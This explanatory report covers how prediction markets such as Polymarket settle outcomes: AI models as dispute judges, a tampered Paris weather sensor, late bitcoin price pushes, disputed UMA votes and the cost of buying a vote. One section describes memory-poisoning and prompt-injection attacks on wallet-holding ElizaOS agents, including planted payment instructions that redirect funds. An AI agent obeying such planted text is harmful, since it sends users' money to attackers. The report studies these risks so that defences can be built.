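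Three people from Kleros, including its founder Federico Ast, describe a later test in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. AI models were given 99 disputes that human jurors at Kleros had already decided, with the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors. The disputes were between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers.

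ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human result. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same ruling as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases and a different one in 11. Ten of those 11 rulings changed from the customer to the company, so customers won 5 cases under Opus 4.8.

The difference came mainly from how the models treated missing evidence. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon offered no proof that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 rated the case for fraud as strong and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also rated Lemon's defence as weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

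A prediction market could have the same problem. If the Paris station's gauge broke and the only evidence of rain was a few photographs, one model might answer YES based on them, while another might answer NO because nobody had proved that a millimetre fell. Both models could have read the evidence correctly. Market rules could prevent some of these disagreements by stating how the market resolves when proof is missing.

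These results show that changing the model, or just updating it, can favour one side. A company that knew this could write its preferred model into its contracts. Ast and his co-authors suggest disclosing the exact version and using panels of several models to average out their biases. The results don't show which model was more accurate, because the human rulings may also have been wrong.

A panel would help only if its members were biased in different directions. Based on the numbers above, a majority of the three models tested would have ruled for the customer in four to seven of the 99 cases, so the panel would have favoured the company more than Opus 4.7 did alone.

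## Manipulating the evidence, the price or the agent

People with money in a market may have a reason to falsify the evidence that decides it. If they do, a proposer who follows the rules exactly will report a false result. Traders can also move the price that settles a market, or plant text that changes what an agent does with its wallet.

### The airport sensor in Paris

In April 2026, Polymarket ran daily markets on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them using a single Météo-France sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature on 15 April reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. The sensor had shown a similar jump of about 4°C on the evening of 6 April. Each jump set that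 day's high, and the markets for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets.

One trader had bet that the high on 15 April would not be 18°C. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), the trader staked $119, about 20 times their usual bet, and made a profit of $21,398. These figures imply a price of about half a cent per token, so the implied probability of a new high was roughly 1 in 180. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the jump.

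DL News reports that Météo-France filed a police complaint about tampering, citing the sensor's data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments. A popular theory that someone used a hair dryer was unverified, according to Euronews (2026). Police were still investigating when NPR published its report on 23 April, and the trader had deleted the account by then. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* found no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings.

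The oracle could have worked as designed and still paid the wrong people, because the rules named the sensor and a proposer who reported its reading was following them. To challenge that report, a disputer would have had to risk a deposit on persuading voters to ignore the named source. An AI agent that fetched the reading would have made the same report faster.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but the basic weakness remained because one instrument still decided the result. Using the median of three stations would make tampering harder. If the stations recorded highs of 18.5°C, 18.8°C and 19.0°C, and someone raised the middle reading to 21.9°C, the median would rise only to 19.0°C. Gensyn, which is developing its own oracle, points out in *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* that using more sources also costs more.

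News reports are also vulnerable to pressure. Insurance Journal reports that an Israeli journalist said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. If he had given in, the altered article could have misled a human proposer as easily as a language model. Requiring reports from several outlets would help only if each outlet checked the facts independently.

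### Pushing the price of bitcoin

A trader can manipulate a market on an asset's price without falsifying anything, because trading the asset changes the price that settles the market. Earlier research found that attempts to manipulate prediction markets did little lasting damage, but traders in those markets couldn't control the event itself.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract, which launched on 12 February 2026. At the time, the contract compared one Chainlink price at the start of the five minutes with one at the end. Chainlink combines data from many exchanges, but this gives limited protection against manipulation because traders who exploit price differences keep the exchanges' prices close together. The price on Binance, the largest exchange, was typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's. The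 median price change over five minutes was only 0.066%, or $66 at a bitcoin price of $100,000, so a small push in the last seconds could change the winner.

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after the launch and found that net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of each five-minute period. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in contracts whose odds were still close to even ten seconds before the end. In those contracts, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds. News about bitcoin would have had a lasting effect, so the reversal suggests that many of the late orders were unrelated to news.

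To find contracts in which a push might have decided the result, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same contract. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which gave 1,613 of 16,073 contracts, each with a final flow at least 16 times the typical level. Because they chose the cutoff, the one-tenth share is not an estimate of how common manipulation was.

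The table shows how often the less likely side won when a large push favoured it, compared with contracts that had no large push. It covers the first eight weeks of the contract and a later period in which Polymarket settled it on a 60-second average.

| Favourite's price before the end | Single price: with push | Single price: no large push | Average: with push | Average: no large push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
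| $0.50–0.60 | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| $0.70–0.80 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| $0.90–1.00 | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The difference between 34.2% and 1.0% probably overstates the effect of deliberate manipulation. Large orders against the favourite move bitcoin's price, so they would lead to more upsets whatever the traders' motives. Averaging would also reduce the influence of innocent late orders.

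The timing of the trades is stronger evidence. The extra trading appeared when the contract launched and was heaviest in near-even contracts, where pushing the price could most easily change the result. After Polymarket changed the settlement rule, the extra trading was no longer heavier in near-even contracts than in others. People trading bitcoin for unrelated purposes would have had no reason to respond to that change.

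The bitcoin trades might have been hedges by market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell tokens. A market maker who has sold many Up tokens can buy bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation because the market makers' positions built up steadily during each contract, while the bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end. They also note that a token priced near $1 or zero hardly responds to bitcoin's price, so there was little to hedge in the contracts with the most surprising upsets.

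### Who gained and what stopped it

Dai and colleagues identified 821 of 243,155 wallets as probable manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the contracts with large pushes and roughly broke even in the rest. In the large-push contracts, market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million. Market makers may have escaped most of the losses by withdrawing their offers. Toward the end of near-even contracts, the amount on offer close to the current price was about 64% lower than in other contracts.

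These totals are less certain than the trading pattern, because Dai and colleagues selected the wallets by their profits. Each wallet had traded in at least five of the large-push contracts and made at least $2,000 in them. Some traders would meet these criteria by luck, and lucky traders would also do no better than average in other contracts.

The manipulators' costs seem to have been low relative to their possible gains. The typical ten-second flow earlier in the large-push contracts was about $18,000, so a push 16 times as large meant about $290,000 in net trading. A trader who bought that much bitcoin and soon resold it at a price 0.05% lower would lose $145 plus fees. Someone with 20,000 tokens would gain $2,000 on average by raising their chance of winning by ten percentage points.

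This work requires speed and capital but little judgement, so it suits a scripted bot better than an AI agent. An agent is more likely to be the victim than the manipulator. It might buy a token at $0.95 because the outcome looks nearly certain, without allowing for the chance that someone will move the price in the last few seconds.

Dai and colleagues propose longer contracts as one solution. In each round of trading in their model, an informed trader arrives with probability π and trades in the direction of bitcoin's true value. Otherwise, someone buys or sells at random. A final push can change the winner only if the earlier buy and sell orders were nearly balanced. The chance of this is 1/2 after one round and (1 − π²)/2 after two, and it approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. If π is 0.4, the chance is 42% after two rounds and about 10% after ten.

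The fifteen-minute contract gives some support to this prediction. It settled on the same kind of price, but trading increased by only about 7% during the final ten seconds, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

Averaging the settlement price is another solution. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect. Polymarket announced the change on 30 July 2026, a month after the first version of the study appeared, and extended the average for five-minute contracts to 60 seconds on 14 August. Late pushes then stopped helping the less likely side, as the table shows.

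Dai and colleagues also identified 921 wallets as probable manipulators in the 79 days before the switch. Those wallets made $7.4 million in large-push contracts in that time and only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some decline was likely even without a new rule, because the researchers chose the wallets for their earlier success. Tracking a group of wallets across two periods under the old rule would show how much of the decline to expect from luck alone.

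A trader could still try to push the price for the whole minute. Dai and colleagues found little sign that traders did this. Some trading moved to earlier in the minute, but it was not concentrated in contracts with near-even odds.

### When a bot relies on the market price

A trader can also influence a reporting bot that uses the prediction market's own price as evidence. The overseer in UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot marks an answer as unsafe if the price implies a probability of at least 85% for the opposite outcome. This check helps when a data service returns a wrong number and traders know better, but it also gives traders a way to block a correct answer.

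If Paris stays dry and the bot correctly answers NO, a trader can delay that answer by keeping the price of YES at $0.85 or more. As long as the price stays there, the overseer will reject NO and the bot will answer Too Early instead.

That could be expensive, since anyone who knows it didn't rain will sell the trader YES tokens at $0.85. Buying 10,000 would cost $8,500, and the tokens would end up worthless. In a market with few traders, a much smaller sum might be enough.

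The bot only published its answers, so a delay would not have held up anyone's payout, and a human proposer could have reported NO anyway. The risk would be greater in a market where such a bot was the only reporter. UMA was also researching whether the bot could start work automatically once the odds crossed a threshold. If it did, a trader could trigger it early by moving the odds, although the bot would still have to find evidence for an answer.

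The price is a poor check on tampered evidence because traders bet on how the market will settle. Once the airport sensor showed a new high, even someone who knew the reading was false had a reason to buy the tokens that were going to win. A bot that compared the sensor with the market price would probably have found that they agreed.

Gensyn argues that an oracle's first report should depend only on the facts, not on who has bet what, and calls this credible neutrality. UMA's 85% check lacks it because a large enough bet can change the bot's answer.

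### Planted instructions and false memories

An attacker can also target the agent itself. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a web page or chat message. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan et al., 2025) studies a more persistent version of the attack on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that can hold wallets and talk to people on several platforms. A defence stopped basic prompt injections, but ElizaOS saves records of successful transactions and includes them in the text the model reads later. An attacker who imitates the format of these records can make a false instruction look like part of the agent's own history.

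For example, an attacker might plant a false memory that all payments must go to a certain address. The agent could then send money there days later, when an honest user asks it to pay someone else. The attack can also spread between platforms. Patlan and colleagues planted a memory through Discord, and it affected a user on X because all of ElizaOS's plug-ins share the same memory.

The survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes CrAIBench, a test with more than 150 blockchain tasks and over 500 attack cases. The models tested were much more vulnerable to false memories than to ordinary prompt injections. Further training of the models worked considerably better than defences designed for prompt injection, which gave little protection once the memory was corrupted.

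A wallet that pays only approved recipients would block a payment to an attacker's address, but the attacker can also profit without a payment from the agent. For example, the attacker could buy YES tokens in the Paris rain market at $0.30 and plant a false forecast where trading agents are likely to find it. Agents that believe the forecast might buy those tokens at $0.60, and the wallet's limits would allow these orders.

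Thieves can take an agent's funds without deceiving the model. In March 2025, an intruder took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from AIxbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrencies on X. Its maintainer said that the intruder had accessed the agent's control dashboard and queued two replies that triggered the transfers. Better training would not have prevented this, because the intruder was using the same controls as the agent's operators. A spending cap or a second signature might have, if the intruder couldn't change those settings from the dashboard.

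Planted text could also cause a reporting agent to submit a false result. The accuracy tests by Chainlink, Kota, and Bosse and colleagues used ordinary search results, so they don't show how often planted text would succeed. The link filter in UMA's bot would not stop such an attack, because a planted page also has a link.

Gensyn warns that predictable errors make a model easy to attack. For example, models tend to side with whichever version of events sounds more confident, and are less reliable in some languages and subjects. Before placing a bet, an attacker who can run the same model privately can find out which false evidence it accepts.

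### Which attacks a challenge can stop

A challenge works when someone can show that a report conflicts with the market's rules. It offers little protection when the attacker has changed the source named in those rules, and none when the money has already left an agent's wallet.

| Target | Main cost to the attacker | Who could do it | Would a challenge help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather sensor | A small bet and the risk of prosecution | Someone with access to the instrument | Probably not, because the report matches the named source |
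| Bitcoin's price at settlement | Trading losses and fees | A fast trader with several hundred thousand dollars | No, because the market settles automatically |
| Market price used by a bot | Losses on overpriced tokens | A trader with enough money to hold the price | It isn't needed if someone else can report |
| Evidence read by a reporting agent | Publishing false text, plus a bet | Anyone who can put text where the agent looks | Yes, if a disputer checks better evidence in time |
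| Instructions or memory of an agent with a wallet | Sending a message | Anyone whose text the agent reads or saves | No, because the transfer is final |

Bankless' *Polymarket Integrates Chainlink to Automate Resolutions* explains that Polymarket adopted automatic settlement to reduce delays and disputes. A challenge window in the bitcoin markets would not have stopped the price pushes, because the price did reach the level Chainlink recorded.

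If a fake article deceives a reporting agent, a person who looks up the Paris station's measurement can dispute the report, but the article may also deceive a checking agent similar to the reporting agent.

A challenge could also work against a tampered sensor if the rules excluded, for example, any reading more than 3°C above those of the two nearest stations. A disputer could make that comparison within the usual two-hour window, whereas physically inspecting the sensor would probably take longer.

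## Disputed markets of 2025 and 2026 and who decided them

In most of the largest disputes on Polymarket, traders broadly agreed about what had happened but argued over whether it met the market's rules. UMA's token holders then settled the question, often with more than 95% of the vote. In May 2026, three news organisations published investigations into who these voters are and whether they had bet on the results.

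### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in bets depended on whether the United States and Ukraine would sign a deal on Ukrainian minerals before the end of the month. DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* reports that the two countries signed no deal, but the market settled as YES.

A trader who goes by 50-Pence told DL News that he had proposed YES. He argued that the US Treasury Secretary had promised on television that a deal would come the next day, and that the deal's later collapse did not undo the announcement. That would be a good argument if the rules required only an announcement, but DL News describes them as requiring a signature.

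A person with direct knowledge of the case told DL News that the proposer deliberately chose a weekend, when fewer people were watching. Someone disputed the proposal anyway. People then allegedly flooded UMA's Discord server with messages urging token holders to vote YES. Mr Ozi, a pseudonymous investigator, said the wallet that made the proposal had bet $200,000 on YES. 50-Pence denied that he wins by cheating.

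Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that one wallet cast about 25% of the votes and swung the result. It could not have done so alone, because even under UMA's old threshold an answer needed half of all staked tokens. Other holders with at least as many tokens must also have voted YES. UMA keeps votes sealed until the reveal phase, so the wallet's owner could have influenced those holders only by telling people beforehand how the wallet would vote.

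Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" but refused to give refunds. Yellow describes the proposer whitelist as a response to the case. The whitelist makes it harder for an unknown trader to file such a report, but it did not change who votes on a dispute.

### Zelensky's suit

Three months later, traders disagreed about whether President Zelensky had worn a suit in public before the market's deadline. He had attended a NATO summit in June 2025 in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Supporters of YES pointed out that some news outlets had called this a suit, but supporters of NO replied that there was no consensus among credible outlets that it was one. UMA's voters chose NO.

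DL News initially described the argument as a $14 million dispute, but The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) gives the market's volume as $237 million. Trading continues during a dispute, which probably explains most of the difference. If so, most of the money changed hands after the photographs were public, between people betting on how the voters would interpret one word.

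Four Polymarket users told DL News that a group of rich traders looked for vaguely worded markets like this one and argued for the answer they had bet on, sometimes from several accounts to suggest a consensus. The two traders the users named denied it, and DL News could not confirm that the group had influenced the suit market.

DL News found that prominent members of a private Discord channel had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because people who read rules carefully would also do well in markets that depend on the rules, and prominent members of a trading group are likely to be better traders than average.

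### When Polymarket explains its own rules

In two markets in 2026, the voters followed a note Polymarket had published on how to read the question. The smaller market, with about $12 million in bets, was on whether Donald Trump would talk to Chinese President Xi Jinping in March. When reporters asked Trump that month whether he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, he answered, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report calls between the two leaders, never confirmed a conversation.

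Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, that the implied probability of YES began to climb on the evening of 29 March and reached 96.5%, although there was no fresh news of a call. The likely cause was a Discord message in which a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a YES vote. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides and the market resolved to NO, so at least in this case, Polymarket's opinion counted for more than the large voter's.

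A larger dispute concerned Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, which had not sold any bitcoin since 2022. The market's question was "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" On 1 June, the company disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. By then, the market's trading volume had passed $60 million.

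Polymarket added a note that same day that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. Two NO reports were disputed, and the question went to a vote. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power supported NO.

Traders who had bought YES argued that the outcome depended on when Strategy sold, not when the public found out. Two of them sued Polymarket in July, and The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports their claim that the filing was the market's designated source. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes token holders on Discord defending NO by arguing that the announcement came too late.

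Without a cutoff for evidence, a market could pay out on NO and turn out to be wrong a month later. But if the cutoff is the same moment as the deadline, the market is partly a bet on how quickly the news is published. The deadline of 31 May was a Sunday and Strategy disclosed its sale on the Monday, so the voters' reading excluded the sale. A rule that allowed a few extra days for evidence would have avoided the problem.

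Versions of the market with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved to YES without a dispute. Both the sale and the filing came before those dates, so these resolutions don't support either side.

A YES token cost about 12 cents while the vote was pending. Nobody doubted the sale by then, so the price mostly reflected the chance that voters would ignore Polymarket's note. The trader willo2, who claimed to have lost $500,000 on bets placed on 1 June, argued that voters could not ignore the note because UMA has to respect the rules as Polymarket writes them. The research arm of the financial company Galaxy asked whether the original rules or the later note should govern. Polymarket's policy does not let a clarification change a question's fundamental intent, but this does not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about that intent.

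### The Iran peace deal

A much larger dispute followed two weeks later, over whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal". Polymarket ran a series of markets on this question with different deadlines. Under the rules of one of them, reproduced in Struct (2026), a qualifying agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities between the two countries had ended or would permanently cease. Explicitly temporary agreements, such as an extension of the ceasefire announced in April, did not count.

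Both governments announced an agreement over the weekend before the 15 June deadline. Yellow's *Polymarket Freezes $345M Iran Bet Over One Word* quotes Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, calling the agreement an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". Someone proposed YES on Sunday night, and others disputed it. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that trading in the series had passed $345 million by Monday.

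Both sides could cite the text of the agreement. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* quotes a clause declaring a permanent end to military operations and another committing the two countries to reach a final agreement within 60 days. Supporters of YES could argue that the rules required only a lasting end to hostilities, which the first clause declared. Supporters of NO thought an agreement to negotiate a final agreement was interim, especially since Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions against it were still open to negotiation.

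The two sides also disagreed about the date. According to Ynetnews, the rules for the June market required an official signing or clear public confirmation by both governments. Trump signed the memorandum on 17 June, two days after the deadline, but he had written on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised it. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* notes that statements of intent or progress did not qualify, so the voters also had to decide whether the American and Iranian statements went further than that.

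On the day he signed it, Trump called the agreement "a memorandum of understanding" and said the US would resume bombing if he didn't like it. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the voting power was already behind YES by then. His remark was strong evidence that he did not regard the peace as permanent. But it came after the deadline, so voters applying the principle from the Strategy market would have had to disregard it.

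The market resolved to YES. Ynetnews reports final volumes of $177.37 million for the June deadline and $478.91 million for the whole series. The bet was on what the two governments had agreed, not on whether they would keep to it. Attacks continued after the agreement and made the result look absurd to many people, but they don't show that the voters misread the rules.

One losing bettor, Omer Aganihu, analysed the vote and found that 565 people had taken part. The largest holder had 16.7% of the votes and the seven largest had 50.3%, all of them for YES. An answer needs 65% of all staked tokens. The seven could therefore block any answer, since the other voters held only 49.7%, but they could not pass one by themselves, and nearly all the other voters agreed with them. Aganihu's figures don't quite support Ynetnews's conclusion that seven people effectively decided the outcome.

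### Other disputes up to December 2026

Several other disputes involved large sums:

- In late 2025, a market on whether Polymarket's American exchange would open by 31 December had attracted over $59 million in bets. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) explains that the company had let in a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. Polymarket had both written the rules and controlled the event.
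- In March 2026, a market with more than $115 million in bets was stuck on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei had ceased to be Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that traders were arguing over the timeline of the attack.
- In another market, the question was whether Israel and Hezbollah would agree to a ceasefire. Israel had instead reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and Yellow reports that 87% of the vote went to counting it.

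The most recent case is still open. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported on 6 December that people had disputed two YES reports in a market on whether anyone would move coins from the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. The rules count only wallets that Arkham, a blockchain analytics company, labels as Satoshi's, and a transaction stops counting if Arkham removes the label. As with the temperature markets in Paris, the result depends on a single source, in this case a company's judgement rather than an instrument. No one can establish that the answer is NO until the observation period ends on 31 December.

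### Three investigations of the voters

Later articles often mix up the three investigations of May 2026, which used different data and measured different things. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* summarises Bloomberg's investigation. Chepkova and Yellow summarise the Wall Street Journal's, and Devor carried out the third for Barron's.

| | Bloomberg | Wall Street Journal | Barron's |
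|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Three years | One year | A recent four months |
| Concentration of votes | Nine wallets cast about half of all the tokens ever voted on Polymarket disputes | In most disputes, the ten largest wallets had more than half of the votes | Not measured across the sample |
| Voters who also trade | Not among the reported findings | At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts | Not measured for voters as a whole |
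| Voters with a bet on the dispute | Not among the reported findings | Nearly one in five disputes | 36 of 50 sampled votes |

Bloomberg's figure is a total over three years, not a measure of who holds tokens today, but *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) presents it as showing that nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in these votes. The nine wallets may belong to fewer than nine people, or some may vote on behalf of many.

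Even so, the concentration is striking because more than 6,400 addresses had voted, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes Bloomberg's finding that the nine wallets "essentially always voted together and for the winning position".

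That finding is consistent with collusion, but it would also be expected if most votes were easy. UMA's votes are usually lopsided, so almost any nine active voters would tend to agree with each other and win. A better test would be whether the nine still voted together in close votes.

The Wall Street Journal found that voters had a bet on the outcome just under 20% of the time, while Barron's found 72%. Chance can't explain the gap, since a random sample of 50 with Barron's result would imply a true share between about 58% and 83%. The investigations covered different periods and may have used different methods to connect voting wallets to trading accounts. Both figures could be too low, because voters can trade from a wallet with no visible link to their voting wallet.

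In all 36 cases that Devor found, the voters with bets voted for the answer that would pay them. Honest voters would often do this too, because someone who sincerely thinks that a dark jacket and matching trousers are a suit will both buy YES and vote YES. It would be more revealing to know how these people voted when Polymarket's clarification or the rest of the voters went against their bets.

The majorities of 98.6% and 99% in the Strategy and Iran votes suggest that many voters chose the answer they expected to win. Traders disagreed about the rules, and some of that disagreement would probably have appeared in the votes if voters had interpreted the rules independently. DL News saw a conversation in which a token holder admitted voting against their own view of how a market should have resolved. UMA encourages this by rewarding voters who match the final result, and a note from Polymarket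 or a message from a large holder makes the likely winner easier to guess.

### The replies of UMA and Polymarket

In response to Barron's, Polymarket said that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous twelve months. The percentage is small partly because Polymarket creates so many markets. Outlook Money reports nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year, which at 0.21% would imply about 950,000 markets. If that total includes the contracts that Chainlink settles, many of the 950,000 could never have gone to a UMA vote. The five-minute bitcoin series alone adds 288 markets a day.

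Disputes involve a much larger share of the money than Polymarket's percentage suggests. Bloomberg found that UMA's voters settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 in a month half a year earlier. The 230 contracts had a combined volume of more than $1 billion, about 3% of the $33 billion that Kota gives for all of Polymarket's trading in 2025. That single month of disputes is about fourteen times the share suggested by Polymarket's percentage, though the money that depends on UMA's voters is still a minority of the total.

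Disputes are also becoming more common. Devor counted 354 votes tied to Polymarket in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. His figure may be higher than Bloomberg's for April because it includes votes that decided only who got the deposits from a first dispute.

The penalty for a losing vote is too small to support Polymarket's further argument that slashing gives voters a strong reason to vote correctly whatever bets they hold. At the $0.51 per UMA token that Devor gives, a voter with 10,000 staked tokens, worth about $5,100, loses $5.10 for choosing the losing answer. A bet of a few hundred dollars would easily outweigh that penalty.

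Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, gave a better reply when he told Barron's that the votes of people with bets had not changed any outcome. This is plausible, since removing a few small voters from a 98% majority would leave the answer the same. But his reply covers only the tokens these people voted with, not the influence they may have on others by arguing on Discord or announcing a large vote early. He had told DL News in 2025 that UMA's voters generally treat people with large positions in ambiguous markets "with suspicion".

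Some voters openly defend voting on markets in which they have bets. One of them, known as Scout, admitted to the Wall Street Journal that he did so regularly. He thought the alternative was to leave the decision to people who had no conflict of interest but also no understanding. He has a point, because few people would study the wording of an obscure market if they had no money in it. However, traders should contribute what they know by presenting evidence rather than by voting. A group called UMA.rocks removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

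Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, told the Journal that Polymarket should decide disputes itself. That would make it clear who was responsible, but Polymarket would then have judged the market on its own US launch. Devor reports that Polymarket has already refunded traders in at least one market because it believed UMA had reached the wrong answer. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, conceded in March 2026 that the process was "messy" and said fixes were coming.

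### Wording, concentrated votes and conflicts of interest

Ambiguous wording played a part in all the main cases, and it is enough to explain the dispute over the suit. In the Strategy market, Polymarket could have avoided the ambiguity by saying at the start whether the sale or its confirmation had to come before the deadline. Galaxy recommends setting such criteria when a market opens. The Iran market already had a definition of "permanent", but the agreement met one part of it and arguably failed another.

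Some critics would replace the vote with automatic settlement. The Defiant describes a system on Hyperliquid, another blockchain, in which the network's computers settle each contract by running software that checks a source named in advance. Such software could have read the date in Strategy's filing, but only if the rules had specified which date mattered. It would have been less useful for deciding whether a memorandum amounted to permanent peace.

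Concentrated votes mattered most clearly in the minerals market, where one wallet supplied as much as half the support YES needed. In the Iran vote, the seven largest holders could have blocked the result, but there is no sign that they forced it. Large holders may have less influence than their share of the votes suggests when Polymarket has published a view, as in the Trump and Xi market.

The minerals case also has the clearest conflict of interest, if Mr Ozi was right about the $200,000 bet. In the Trump and Xi market, Devor found two voters who had bet on NO and voted for it. In the Iran market, Aganihu found at least three wallets that had bet on YES and voted for it, but he had lost about $2,300 betting on NO, which gave him a reason to see the result as unfair.

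### No dispute traced to an AI agent

No published investigation has traced any of these disputes to an AI agent. When journalists found the person behind a disputed report or vote, as with 50-Pence and Scout, it was a human willing to argue about it. Most of the other voters are anonymous, so some could be agents or people who let a model choose their votes. Agents could also have written some of the messages that flooded UMA's Discord server, but traders with several accounts could have written those themselves. The only AI tool mentioned in the investigations is the coding assistant Barron's used to search blockchain records for voters with bets.

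## What it costs to control a staked vote

UMA pays its voters for agreeing with one another, and Polymarket's contract pays out according to the answer they agree on. Someone who controls enough of the vote can therefore make a false answer official. An attacker could buy tokens, bribe other holders, or use a large share they already own, and the costs of these methods differ greatly.

### Why voters would tell the truth

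The theory goes back to *SchellingCoin* (2014), by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin describes two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people pick 100,000 because it is the only round number on the list and they expect the other prisoner to notice this too.

Buterin proposed using the same effect to get facts onto a blockchain. Participants would submit a sealed figure, such as the price of ether in dollars, and later reveal it. Those whose figures fell in the middle half of the answers would earn a reward. He argued that the truth is the strongest Schelling point because people can arrive at it separately, without first having to agree on an answer as liars must.

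*Kleros Long Paper v1.0.0* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020) uses the example of a vote on whether it rained in Paris that morning. Voters in the majority gain 10% of their coins, and those in the minority lose 10%. If q is the probability that most people vote YES, a YES vote earns an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) percent, which is positive when q is above one half. A voter's own opinion about the rain matters only as a clue to how others will vote. If everyone expected a YES majority, voting YES would be profitable even if the morning had been dry.

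Some questions have no obvious Schelling point. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the concept, asked where people would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. Lesaege and colleagues say the usual answer is noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, while Oxford Law Blogs (2026) gives Times Square at noon. Two honest voters could likewise disagree about whether a dark jacket and matching trousers are a suit. Lesaege and colleagues accept that honest jurors will sometimes lose money on subjective cases, and argue that the system works as long as those jurors make money overall.

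The contract can't distinguish honest agreement from a successful attack. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, compares a vote in which 80% honestly support B with one in which the 80% are attackers and bribed voters. Both leave the same record on the blockchain, so the only protection is to make the attack too expensive.

### How many tokens an attacker needs

Suppose honest voters have staked H tokens and an attacker stakes A more. The attacker's share of the stake is A/(A + H). To force a false answer, this share must reach the threshold t, which means

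A ≥ t·H/(1 − t)

To block the true answer, the attacker only has to keep the honest share, H/(A + H), below t. This requires

A > (1 − t)·H/t

UMA does not need to publish its total stake for us to estimate H. According to Lee, in *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a proposal from June 2026, UMA was paying stakers 4,102,488 tokens a year, a return of 20.7%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 19.8 million staked tokens. CoinMarketCap's *UMA price* gives $0.2051 per token on 4 December 2026, a record low. If all current stakers are honest and the price stays the same while the attacker buys, the costs are as follows:

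| Goal | Tokens needed | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|
| Force a false answer, 65% threshold | 36.8 million | $7.5 million |
| Block the true answer, 65% threshold | 10.7 million | $2.2 million |
| Do either under the old 50% threshold | 19.8 million | $4.1 million |

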